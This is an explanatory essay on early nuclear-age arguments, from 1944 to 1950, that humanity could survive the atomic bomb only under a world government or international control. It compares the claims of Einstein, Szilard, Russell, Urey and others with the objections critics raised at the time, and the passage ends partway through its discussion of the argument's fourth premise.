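# Early nuclear-age claims that world government was necessary for survival

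## What changed in August 1945?

Between 1945 and 1950, many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb, and many politicians, lawyers and writers, argued that humanity could survive nuclear weapons only under a world government. Others wanted only an international body to control the world's uranium and the plants that turn it into bomb material. Neither came into being. The scientists who argued for world government knew more about the weapon than almost anyone else, and some of their technical forecasts held up well, which makes their other claims harder to dismiss.

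### One bomb, one city

At 8:15 on the morning of 6 August 1945, an atomic bomb dropped from a single American aircraft exploded over the Japanese city of Hiroshima. An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in the core of an atom, splits the core of a heavy atom such as uranium. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. The reaction is over in about a millionth of a second.

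The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry into the effects of wartime bombing, studied the ruins and published *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* in 1946. At Hiroshima, the blast levelled the city centre. Fires started almost at once over a wide, flat area and drew in air from all sides, creating a wind of 30 to 40 miles an hour that fed them. This firestorm burned out 4.4 square miles. The Survey estimated that 70,000 to 80,000 people were dead or missing and about as many were injured. *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, compiled by the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that had built the bomb, gives 66,000 dead. Hiroshima also lost most of the people who might have treated the wounded. Of its more than 200 doctors, about 30 could do their normal work a month later. Three of its 45 civilian hospitals remained usable.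 The bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima killed 35,000 to 40,000 people, and hills confined the worst of the damage to one valley.

The atomic bomb allowed one aircraft to do damage that had previously required a large fleet. Doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers, according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. With enough atomic bombs, a fleet of that size could now attack 220 cities. The death toll was not new, since the American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had destroyed nearly 16 square miles and killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. Nor did the bomb destroy everything in Hiroshima. The city's large factories stood on the outskirts, and the investigators judged that plants responsible for nearly three quarters of its output could have been running again within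 30 days.

*The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* included a table of Japanese and American population densities, from which American readers could work out what such an attack would mean for them. The centre of Hiroshima had held about 35,000 people per square mile, compared with 145,000 in Manhattan on a working day. In London, an early commentator, probably H. E. Wimperis of the Chatham House study group on atomic energy, wrote that relations between sovereign states could never be quite the same again. Chatham House republished the piece in *The atomic bombing of Japan* (2025).

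### Who built it, and why they expected company

The Manhattan Project, a secret American wartime programme under army command, built the bomb. The government released an official account of the project within a week of Hiroshima. Its *General Summary*, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, listed scientific groups at Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Los Alamos, and industrial ones at Clinton in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Most uranium will not explode. Separating out the rare form that will, or making plutonium to use instead, took enormous plants and large quantities of ore.

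The politics started in Chicago at the Metallurgical Laboratory, whose name was a cover for work on nuclear reactors. The laboratory had largely solved its main problems before the war ended, so its staff had time to think about what came next. According to CERN Courier, they concluded that nobody could keep the underlying ideas secret and that many countries would be able to make bombs if they could get the material.

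The laboratory's first attempt to write this down was the Jeffries Report, formally the "Prospectus on Nucleonics". Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, reconstructs its history from the archive copy. Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from industry, proposed the study on 13 July 1944 in a letter to the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, and his committee delivered it on 18 November. The committee coined "nucleonics", on the model of "electronics", as a name for the whole field of nuclear science and technology, but the word did not catch on. Jeffries had warned in his letter that it would be "impossible to stop the scientific world" from taking up the subject feverishly after the war. The report called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history.

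Historians remember the document for that call, but the report also covered much else. The first three of its seven sections dealt with the history and current state of nuclear science, and its later pages discussed how universities, government and private industry should divide the work in peacetime. Eilbert points out that Alice Kimball Smith, whose 1965 book shaped later accounts, left out those first three sections when she reprinted the text. The Jeffries Report is therefore decent evidence that the idea of international control was current in Chicago nine months before Hiroshima, but poor evidence that it dominated thinking there.

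Others had reached similar views by then. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who knew that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942, urged openness and international cooperation. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected this in September 1944. That month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that a free country could not keep the secret for long.

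The dispute reached a crisis over the use of the bomb. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* quotes Stimson's diary entry of 31 May 1945, in which he wrote that the project might mean "the doom of civilization" or its perfection. The next day the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic matters, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton took the news back to Chicago. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group there under the physicist James Franck formed its own committee and finished its answer by 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it.

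*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) examined the ways the United States might protect itself alone and found fault with each. Secrecy would fail because the basic physics was common knowledge. The British already knew almost everything except some engineering processes, and Soviet scientists had understood the essentials in 1940. A monopoly on uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very probably had large deposits. Building more and bigger bombs than anyone else would fail because a rival afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by planting bombs in American cities and setting them off together. Scientists had often developed defences against new weapons, but they could not promise one against the atomic bomb.

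The Franck Report guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The first guess was almost exactly right, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The second was far too short, because the Soviet stockpile did not match the American one in number of warheads until the late 1970s.

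Franck and his colleagues thought the only effective alternative to an international agreement was to disperse the country's cities. They estimated that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more, so the United States would have to scatter its people and industry until no area of that size was worth attacking. They knew this sounded extreme and included it to show what would follow without an agreement. They asked that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust on which any agreement depended. The Interim Committee stood by its recommendation to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

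After the war, the case for acting quickly began to appear in official papers. A 1946 paper in the U.S. State Department's published records urged action before other nations had their own bombs, on the grounds that America's lead in the field would shrink with time.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the years from 1944 to 1951 as the period of the debate. Its main dates are these:

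| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1944 | The Jeffries Report goes to Compton |
| 11 June 1945 | Franck's committee completes its report |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada declare for international control through the United Nations |
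| March 1946 | An American committee publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a scheme for such control |
| June 1946 | The United States puts a revised scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 25 June 1950 | North Korea invades South Korea and the Korean War begins |

### World government, world federalism, international control

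Franck and his colleagues thought that protection could come only from "the political organization of the world", but they did not insist on a world government. Their first preference was an authority able to make all resort to force impossible. Failing that, they wrote, a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race could still keep nations off the path to mutual destruction. Much of the later argument depends on which of these two demands a speaker had in mind.

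*World government* means a single authority above all states that makes binding law and, in the strong version, alone holds major weapons. *World federalism* is the programme of creating such a government by federation, with states giving up some powers, especially over war, but keeping control of their internal affairs. *International control* was the 1940s name for placing atomic energy and bomb materials under an international body while leaving states sovereign in everything else, including their armies.

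Suppose that some government secretly builds a plant in a remote valley to make bomb material.

International control would consist of detecting forbidden plants and alerting other governments. The Franck Report describes two ways to do this. Resident agents at the mines could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for large-scale separation, or countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound. Either way, a secret plant would need ore, and missing ore would reveal it. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, favoured an agency with functions of its own over one that only policed. According to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the agency would own all nuclear resources everywhere. This would make detection simpler, because any national uranium plant would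 be a violation, whatever its purpose. But the agency would have no army to act against a violation it found. The Franck Report proposed treating any obstruction of the inspectors as a renunciation of the agreement, which would free other governments to respond but would not close the plant. The lawyer Edwin Borchard saw this difficulty at the time, warning that if individual powers resisted inspection, or the destruction of forbidden works, "the atomic race will be on".

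World federalists wanted a law that applied to the people who built atomic bombs as well as to their governments. A group that met in Dublin, New Hampshire, in October 1945 saw the new United Nations as a mere confederation and recommended replacing it with a government that had federal powers of legislation. *Atomic Bomb*, a commentary in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the proposed laws as binding on both member states and their individual citizens. Federal police would arrest the director of a hidden bomb plant and a federal court would try him, while his country went on running its own schools and taxes. The federalists hoped to stop bomb-building by arresting individuals instead of going to war with their country, just as American federal agents can arrest a counterfeiter in Ohio without fighting the state.

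If the arrest failed, a world government of the strong kind could seize or destroy the plant, and the offending state would have no major weapons to resist with. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, gave some idea of the force involved in 1945, when he called for a United Nations air force with nuclear arms, according to the Wilson Center. His plan provided for enforcement but not a legislature, so it fell short of a world government. A federation could also hold a monopoly on major weapons, since "federal" describes how the world authority and its member states divide their powers, not how heavily the authority is armed.

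### What a claim of necessity commits its author to

The claim that world government was necessary for survival means that survival was impossible without it. Someone could hold this view without believing that world government would guarantee survival, just as fire needs fuel but not all fuel burns.

One case in which the outcome occurs without the condition is enough to refute a claim of necessity. The objections that a world government would have become a tyranny, or that the Soviet Union would never have joined one, do not refute the claim even if they are correct, because a condition can be repellent or unattainable and still be necessary.

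It is hard to test whether survival requires a world government, because survival has no end date. Anyone could check the claim "Without a world government there will be a nuclear war by 1960" on 1 January 1961, but "Without a world government there will be a nuclear war sooner or later" is compatible with any number of peaceful years. A person who says only that survival without world government is *unlikely* is not claiming that world government is necessary. Peaceful decades are evidence against that person's view, but they don't disprove it, since unlikely things happen.

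The Federation of American Scientists, which the bomb's builders founded, published the essay collection *One World or None* in 1946. Introducing a new edition in 2007, Ivan Oelrich wrote in the Federation's *Revisiting One World or None* that world government "is not necessary to address nuclear dangers". This is hard to dispute for the sixty years before he wrote, but surviving that long doesn't show that it will always be true. Oelrich himself was worried about the thousands of American and Russian weapons still on hair-trigger alert.

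No world government was ever formed, though many of these scientists and their allies said the world needed one to survive. The catastrophe they predicted has not happened, and by December 2026 no state had used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

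## Who said world government was necessary, and what did they claim?

On 18 August 1945, twelve days after Hiroshima, three weeklies in two countries printed demands for a world authority over the bomb. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), an editorial from New York, ended with the choice "one world or none", which soon became the slogan of the scientists' movement. Its writer wanted a new conference of nations to set up a world government with final control of atomic energy, and thought that handing the bomb to the United Nations would be far too little.

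People could easily agree on the slogan because it was vague. Those who used it, or similar words, disagreed about what to demand, what disaster would follow if governments refused, how much time was left and how sure anyone could be. These differences matter because evidence can refute one of the claims without refuting another.

### Russell, Cousins and Reves

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had begun his article by 9 August and heard about Nagasaki while writing it. It appeared in the Glasgow weekly Forward on 18 August, and the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has since published the full text. Russell wrote that "either we shall all perish" or people would have to acquire a little common sense. But the war he went on to describe would wipe out the large cities, laboratories and seats of government on both sides and leave small farming communities living much as people did in the Dark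 Ages, without the skill to make more bombs.

Russell called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium and enough troops to guard both, but he did not ask for a world legislature. He thought the idea Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its arms, so he considered two other routes. The United States could use its few years' lead to force disarmament on everyone outside its own alliance, though this would mean "one or two wars", and he expected American respect for international justice to rule it out. Otherwise, one power might emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace alone. All three routes end with somebody holding overwhelming force, which seems to have been Russell's real condition, though he preferred world government by agreement.

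Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review, warned in *Modern Man Is Obsolete* (1945) that if people went on competing as they always had, the result would be war and the "complete obliteration of the human species". He called national sovereignty the most obsolete thing in the new age. He wrote that readers could reject every other argument for world government and consider only the problem of "policing the atom". Yet he also described two opposite courses, either of which would keep humanity alive for "at least a reasonably long period", and only one of them included world government. Taken literally, this means that people could survive without it, though the editorial as a whole argues the opposite.

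Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born writer and publisher, made the same demand in *The Anatomy of Peace*, which came out in 1945, before the first atomic test. He argued that only law creates peace, and that only a world federation could make effective law for individuals instead of for governments. He had already seen two world wars and feared more would follow. The book sold about 800,000 copies in thirty languages.

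The flap of the October 1945 edition carried an open letter from several public figures, including the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and Senator J. William Fulbright. They asked how long the United Nations Charter could last: "With luck, a generation? A century?" They objected to peace depending on luck, but they were not predicting an early catastrophe, since they could imagine that luck lasting a century.

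### Einstein's forecasts

Albert Einstein, who had not worked on the bomb, was the most famous and most persistent advocate of world government. In September 1945 he told an interviewer that a world government was "the only salvation for civilization and the human race" (quoted in Wittner, *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*). Two months later he published an article in the Atlantic Monthly that is hard to reconcile with that statement.

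In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, which the New Zealand Herald reprinted in full, Einstein wrote that he did not believe an atomic war would wipe out civilisation. He thought perhaps two thirds of the people on earth might die, but enough thinking people and enough books would remain to start again. He wrote that war was "sure to come" as long as powerful sovereign states existed, though he declined to say when. He thought the bomb had made this problem more urgent but had not created it.

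Einstein called for a strong world government, to which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would hand over all their military strength. Three men, one from each country, would negotiate the constitution, and the Soviet Union would write the first draft. The new government could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority and so created the instability that leads to war (he named Argentina and Spain), but the Soviet Union would not have to change its own system first. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more.

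According to Time, the radio commentator Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the article, so Einstein may not have chosen every word. But there is decent evidence that the forecast was his own. When readers misunderstood the article, he issued a clarification about the secret of the bomb but did not revise the passage about civilisation. In a private letter that Vassar College's digital library put online in 2025, he mentioned that he had given Swing an interview and that it had caused a brief clamour, but he did not disown any of it.

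In January 1946, Einstein said that only a world government could satisfy humanity's desire for peace, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. Later that year, in the interview *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, he again went further, calling a world authority and "an eventual world state" necessary for survival. The word "eventual" left the timing open.

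Einstein (1947) was gloomier about another war in his second Atlantic article, *Atomic War or Peace*, than he had been in his first. He thought "little civilization would survive" it, though he dismissed the idea that a chain reaction might destroy the planet. He called world government "certain to come in time", even if there were another world war. In that case, he believed, the victor would impose it and could maintain it only by permanently militarising the human race. The remaining question was how much world government "is to be permitted to cost".

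In both Atlantic articles, Einstein treated world government as the only way to avoid an enormous loss, but not as the only way for humanity to continue. This differs from the claim in the interviews. If world government arrives even after the war it was supposed to prevent, some people have survived that war without it and are organised well enough for a victor to rule them.

The 1947 plan was also more detailed than the earlier one. Einstein was now willing to start without the Soviet Union if it refused to join, but would keep a place open for it. The organisation would have no military secrets, Soviet observers could attend every session, and the people of each member country would elect its delegates by secret ballot. He preferred to limit its powers to security. No member could leave, and he accepted that this carried a risk of civil war. He thought the United States had to keep making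 bombs in the meantime, but only to deter an atomic attack.

### Szilard, Urey and the Oak Ridge letters

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who first conceived the nuclear chain reaction, gave the clearest timetable. In a speech in Cincinnati on 15 January 1947, Szilard (1947) called it "easy to agree" that permanent peace required a world government, but thought it would be hard to get there before the next war. He thought a true world government might take one or two generations to develop, while the war he had in mind was perhaps ten or fifteen years away. It would be fought with giant bombs that exploded far from any city and spread radioactive substances through the air, killing people inside buildings that were left standing.

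Szilard therefore proposed seven international agencies, with a budget of about 20 billion dollars a year, to get the world through the decades before a world government. They would ship farm products to Europe, build up consumer industries there and in the Soviet Union, supervise disarmament and atomic energy, and settle large numbers of students abroad. He hoped that agencies that affected people's daily lives would gradually change people's loyalties. The United States would pay about 15 billion dollars a year, a tenth of its national income, and he thought it might have to amend its constitution to do so.

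Szilard was unusual in estimating the chance of success. His colleague Enrico Fermi had once defined a miracle as an event with a probability of less than ten per cent, and Szilard suggested that the world might have one chance in ten of finding the right course fast enough. He therefore thought catastrophe was very likely, but his plan also assumed that, if all went well, the world would survive for a generation or more without a world government.

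Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had worked on separating uranium for the bomb, argued with his colleagues that only a world government could keep the world safe, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. He asked for less than world government in a Chicago radio discussion in June 1946, *The United Nations and the bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946), about the American plan for international control that Bernard Baruch had just presented. Urey saw three choices: do nothing, attack other countries before they had bombs, or secure international control good enough to keep atomic weapons out of war. He expected governments to do nothing, and predicted that this would lead to life under a police state and then, "in a number of years", an atomic war.

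Urey thought other countries would have the bomb in five or ten years, or somewhat longer, which left months for debate and few years for action. Thomas Finletter, a lawyer and former State Department official, told listeners that Baruch's proposals, taken in full, called for a limited form of world government. In September The Spectator (1946) quoted Urey again, and he again spoke of control, saying the only alternative was to start preparing for a third world war.

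John Balderston, Dieter Gruen, W. J. McLean and David Wehmeyer were scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had separated its uranium. They wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, mostly American and British, to ask for advice. According to Inkstick, which draws on the archive in Chicago, more than 100 answered over the following year, and the group compiled a final report in 1947.

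The four wrote that no confederation could bring lasting peace, "but only … a world government", to which all nations would surrender their external sovereignty, including the power to declare war and keep armies. They wanted it soon, and asked their correspondents whether to set it up at once, in the autumn of 1945, or let the United Nations grow into it. They were more cautious about the danger, writing that another war "could mean" the destruction of present civilisation.

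On 13 November 1945, the editorial committee of the atomic scientists at Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories called for international control "with teeth in it", placed above national sovereignty. This vague demand could have meant either a world government or a strong inspectorate.

| Speaker | Condition demanded | Disaster feared | Deadline | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, August 1945 | An armed authority that alone makes atomic bombs | Cities gone, survivors in farming communities | The few years before others have the bomb | War or civilisation "must end" |
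| Cousins, August 1945 | World government | Extinction | Immediate | Survival "absolutely dependent" on avoiding war |
| Reves, 1945 | World federation under law | Recurrent world war | None | Law is the only way to peace |
| Einstein, September 1945, quoted by Wittner | World government | Loss of civilisation and the human race | None | "Only salvation" |
| Einstein, November 1945 | World government holding all military strength | Perhaps two thirds of humanity dead, civilisation restorable | "Quickly" | War "sure to come", date unknown |
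| Oak Ridge group, November 1945, in Inkstick | World government with all external sovereignty | End of present civilisation | Soon | War "could" do this |
| Urey, June 1946, in Finletter and colleagues | Effective international control | Atomic war after life in a police state | Not many years | War will come if governments do nothing |
| Szilard, January 1947 | World agencies now, world government in one or two generations | War with radioactive weapons | Ten or fifteen years | Perhaps one chance in ten of escape |
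| Einstein, November 1947 | World government, without the Soviet Union if need be | Little civilisation left | None | World government certain, with or without a war |

### Stronger and weaker versions

The strongest claim one could assemble from this table is that atomic war will come within a few years and end civilisation unless a single authority takes over all major weapons. None of the nine rows contains the whole claim. Einstein's September remark comes close, but he didn't say when war would come. Cousins warned of extinction and treated the danger as urgent, but he also described another way to survive.

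Some versions of the claim were weaker. Urey asked for less, settling for control of atomic energy. Reves began with lower stakes, another round of world wars rather than the end of civilisation. The Oak Ridge group said "could" instead of "will". Szilard claimed only that *permanent* peace needs a world government, which leaves room for a long peace without one.

The same person often made both stronger and weaker versions of the claim. The strongest tend to appear in interviews, slogans and opening lines, while longer pieces usually allowed for survivors. Russell wrote "we shall all perish" and, a few sentences later, described the surviving farming communities. People may simply write this way when they are trying to alarm the public, and it doesn't make them insincere. But quoting a single line from 1945 is likely to make its author sound more absolute than he was.

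### *One World or None*, on paper and on film

*One World or None*, a 79-page paperback edited by Masters and Way (1946), is the scientists' best-known joint statement. It sold 100,000 copies at a dollar each. Niels Bohr wrote the foreword and Arthur Compton the introduction. The essays have the same range, with most describing the danger and only a few, near the end, proposing a remedy.

Time's *Science* section reviewed the book when it came out. Philip Morrison, who had worked at Los Alamos, imagined an atomic bomb exploding half a mile above Gramercy Park in Manhattan and killing 300,000 people. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, warned of a bomb too powerful for all but the very largest targets, such as greater New York. General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the Army Air Forces, calculated that his B-29s could have done all their damage to Japan in a single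 day with about $200 million worth of atomic bombs. He concluded that destruction from the air had become "too cheap and easy".

Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, explained why even elaborate defences would let a good proportion of the bombs through. Edward Condon pointed out that an enemy might not need aircraft, because a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT would fit under the counter of a candy store. To guard against that, he wrote, the United States would have to become the tightest police state in history.

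In the book's essays on timing, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe thought that almost any industrial nation could begin producing bombs in about five years. Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought the Russians might need only three. He scoffed at General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who had told a Senate committee that they would need 20 to 60 years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after the book was published, so the scientists' estimates were far closer than Groves's.

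The proposed remedies differed. Einstein wrote that there was "only one way out", a supranational organisation able to make war impossible for any country, and the Federation of American Scientists notes in its 2007 introduction that he wanted it to have an army. The columnist Walter Lippmann argued that hardly anyone still believed ordinary treaties between sovereign states could prevent war, and he looked towards a world state whose institutions nobody could yet describe. Urey predicted dictatorship and "deadly fear everywhere" if the arms race went on. Szilard thought an international inspection system, with scientists doing much of the watching, could stop countries from making bombs. Such a system does not need a world government.

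Time's reviewer missed the difference between world government and international control of nuclear weapons. He told readers that to the scientists "the only solution is a world government", and in the next sentence reported Szilard's case for inspection. The Federation's founders had a narrower programme. They wanted openness in the nuclear power industry, so that nobody could make weapons in secret, and then international observation, control and finally destruction of the existing bombs.

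A short animated film with the same title also came out in 1946, sponsored by the National Committee on Atomic Information, an educational body allied with the Federation. Few films before it had tried to depict all-out nuclear war. It showed the bomb's damage laid over American cities and ended with an appeal for control through the United Nations.

### The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists

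In May 1946 Einstein became chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, with Urey as his deputy and Szilard, Bethe and Linus Pauling among the other trustees. Its immediate aim was to raise a million dollars for public education. It circulated six "facts" that it said all scientists accepted. The first four were that bombs would become cheap, plentiful and more destructive, that no military defence existed or could be expected, that other nations could rediscover the processes, and that preparing for atomic war was futile. The fifth was that if war broke out, atomic bombs would "surely destroy our civilization". The sixth was that the only solution was "international control of atomic energy, and ultimately, the elimination of war".

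Einstein, the committee's chairman, had rejected the list's claim about civilisation in the *Atlantic* in 1945. The list also does not mention world government, although he and his deputy had both publicly called for it. The trustees later moved towards calling for world government as international talks went badly. In October 1947 Einstein sent the United Nations an open letter, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations*, describing the organisation as a transitional system on the way to a supranational authority. The committee dissolved in 1951.

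It is hard to establish how many atomic scientists agreed with Einstein. Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, writes that most members of the early scientists' movement saw world government as the best means of survival. Einstein, however, complained in the letter now at Vassar that physicists opposed secret armament but would "shy away" from the final conclusion, a world government that alone had military power. He saw no room for compromise between the two positions.

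A statement that Eugene Rabinowitch prepared for the Atomic Scientists of Chicago partly reconciles the two accounts. Rabinowitch, who was the Franck Report's main author, did not object to world government as an aim. He argued that it was unlikely to be achieved before the arms race became acutely dangerous, and that international controls were therefore the urgent task. A scientist who held this view could believe that lasting safety required a world government and still spend all his time campaigning for inspection. But he would also have to think that something short of world government might get humanity through the most dangerous years.

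### What did Oppenheimer want?

Oppenheimer is the hardest of them to classify, and later writers contradict each other about his position. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, he was one of the leading proponents of world government. But a historian of the world federalist movement, in a piece published by the Global Governance Forum, argues that Oppenheimer never supported a world state or scrapping the United Nations Charter. In the historian's account, he wanted an international authority with sovereign powers over atomic energy alone, free of the great powers' Security Council veto.

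Both accounts rely on an article that Oppenheimer published in the New York Times Magazine in June 1946. He reported that many people had said permanent peace was impossible without world government, and that without peace there would be atomic warfare. "I think one must agree with this," he wrote. The essay in Common Dreams correctly treats the passage as an endorsement. But the plan he was explaining, which he had largely written himself, was the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme for an agency to run the world's uranium mines and reactors. He described it as setting up a world government "in the field of atomic energy", a restriction that the historian insists on.

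The Oppenheimer quotations in the Common Dreams essay are genuine, although the essay argues for a world republic today and its writer had some reason to present him as a supporter. He probably accepted the federalists' premise about permanent peace but asked governments for much less, hoping that a commitment in one field could spread to others. Even this smaller request was failing by January 1948, when he wrote in Foreign Affairs that success "in any short term" seemed rather unlikely.

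## How did the argument run, and what did critics answer at the time?

Few of the people who called for world government set out their reasoning step by step. They were writing articles and speeches for the public, and most of them concentrated on the part they knew best. Put together, though, their pieces make one argument with five premises:

1. Nobody can keep the bomb secret. The Franck Report supplied this premise, and Oppenheimer defended it in public in November 1945.
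2. There is no defence against the bomb. Louis Ridenour made the technical case in *One World or None*.
3. Sovereign states will therefore race to arm. The Franck Report predicted this, and Cousins built much of *Modern Man Is Obsolete* on it.
4. Armed sovereign states sooner or later fight. Einstein put this most bluntly, in his *Atlantic* article of November 1945.
5. Only an authority with a monopoly of force can stop them. Reves supplied the theory in *The Anatomy of Peace*, which Einstein recommended to his readers, and Einstein added the monopoly.

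The conclusion is that humanity can survive only under such an authority. Strictly, this needs two more steps, which writers often left out: that a war between countries with atomic bombs would be an atomic war, and that humanity would not survive one. The Spectator (1945) came close to saying the first in an October editorial, which held that only abstaining from war completely could guarantee that nobody would use the bomb. Einstein denied the second in 1945, so for him the argument showed only that world government was the way to avoid an enormous loss.

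Critics at the time answered almost every step of the argument, and some of their answers were very good. The most interesting critics accepted the premises about secrecy and defence but drew a different conclusion.

### Premise 1: nobody can keep the bomb secret

On 16 November 1945, Oppenheimer told a scientific symposium that the work at Los Alamos had involved "little of fundamental discovery". His talk, *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946), is good evidence for the premise because he had run the laboratory. The bomb had depended on published physics and a great deal of engineering, and Hiroshima had shown everyone that the engineering could succeed. If it had depended on a new insight into nature, other countries might have taken decades to rediscover it.

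The usual objection came from the many Americans who doubted that any other country could afford the bomb, which had cost the United States about two billion dollars. Einstein thought this was a typical American mistake. He wrote that a country needed men, materials and the decision to use them, and that a government with all three could do without the money.

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (Orwell, 1945), which the London weekly Tribune published on 19 October, George Orwell agreed that the Russians would probably have the bomb within a few years. But he pointed out that hardly anyone else would, because the bomb was expensive and required an industrial effort that only three or four countries could make. Before Hiroshima, he recalled, people had imagined that once physicists split the atom, a lone lunatic in a laboratory could blow up civilisation.

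The premise was true of the Soviet Union, which mattered most, but not of countries in general. This distinction was easy to miss in 1945. It helps the critics later in the argument, because two or three governments watching each other are a different problem from twenty.

### Premise 2: there is no defence

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, told a crowd in Washington on 5 October 1945 that people had so far been able to devise a counterweapon or a defence against every weapon. President Truman told Congress much the same later that month. They were roughly right about the history, but it does not follow that a defence against the atomic bomb would be good enough.

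In *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), Bernard Brodie, a historian of naval warfare at Yale, imagined a country whose defences shoot down nine out of ten attacking planes. No air force of the Second World War could have kept up a campaign with such losses, so by the standards of 1944 the defence has won. But if the attacker has sent hundreds or thousands of planes with atomic bombs, the remaining tenth will still destroy the cities.

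Some planners suggested changing the cities instead. They proposed "linear" cities, one mile wide and many miles long, or "cellular" ones made of small units several miles apart, and some estimated the cost at 300 billion dollars. New York, rebuilt as a linear city, would be as long as Pennsylvania. Brodie replied that one bomb could largely destroy a city three miles square, while three well-spaced bombs would completely destroy the same city rebuilt nine miles long and one mile wide. The two extra bombs would cost almost nothing compared with moving a city.

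In 1947, Einstein also objected to dispersal because he thought it would convince the rest of the world that Americans had resigned themselves to atomic war and were preparing for it, which would make such a war more likely.

### Premise 3: sovereign states will race to arm

In Cousins's account, the arms race perpetuates itself because a country that builds bombs out of distrust for its rival gives the rival a reason to distrust it in return.

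The obvious objection is that governments sometimes agree to limit their weapons and then keep the agreement. Frederick Dunn, who directed Yale's Institute of International Studies, wrote in his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which included Brodie's essay, that governments honour most treaties, even at some inconvenience to themselves. He added that the recent complaint about the Washington naval treaty of 1922 was that countries had observed it so well, not that they had broken it.

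But Dunn thought the bomb would put an unusual strain on any treaty. A country would gain only a small advantage by secretly building a few extra battleships, but if it secretly built atomic bombs, it could dictate to everyone who had kept the agreement. "The more states observed the agreement, the greater the reward to the transgressor," he wrote. Inspection could remove the problem only if every government believed it was practically infallible, since mere suspicion of its neighbours might lead a government to start building bombs as a precaution. The closest precedent was the international control of narcotics, where inspectors had uncovered a number of violations but were almost powerless when a national government condoned the trade.

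Brodie offered a different reason to hope that the arms race might stop. He thought that once a country could destroy its rival's cities, it would matter relatively little which of them had more bombs. This was sensible, but the American and Soviet governments did not act on it. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, counts tens of thousands of nuclear weapons built during the Cold War, which makes the scientists' prediction of an arms race one of their most accurate.

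### Premise 4: armed sovereign states sooner or later fight

Einstein wrote that war was sure to come but refused to say when. A reasonable arithmetical argument supports making the prediction without a date, though doing so can look evasive.

Let *h* be the annual risk, meaning the chance that a nuclear war breaks out in a given year. The chance of getting through that year is then 1 − *h*. If the risk is the same every year, and a lucky year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous, the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is

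(1 − *h*)^*T*

Small annual risks add up to large ones:

| Annual risk | Chance of escaping for 10 years | For 80 years | For 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

If the risk were 1% a year, nobody would notice the danger in an ordinary decade, yet humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 80 years and almost no chance of lasting 500. Any constant risk above zero eventually makes destruction almost certain, though it may take much longer, so in this sense "sooner or later" is correct.

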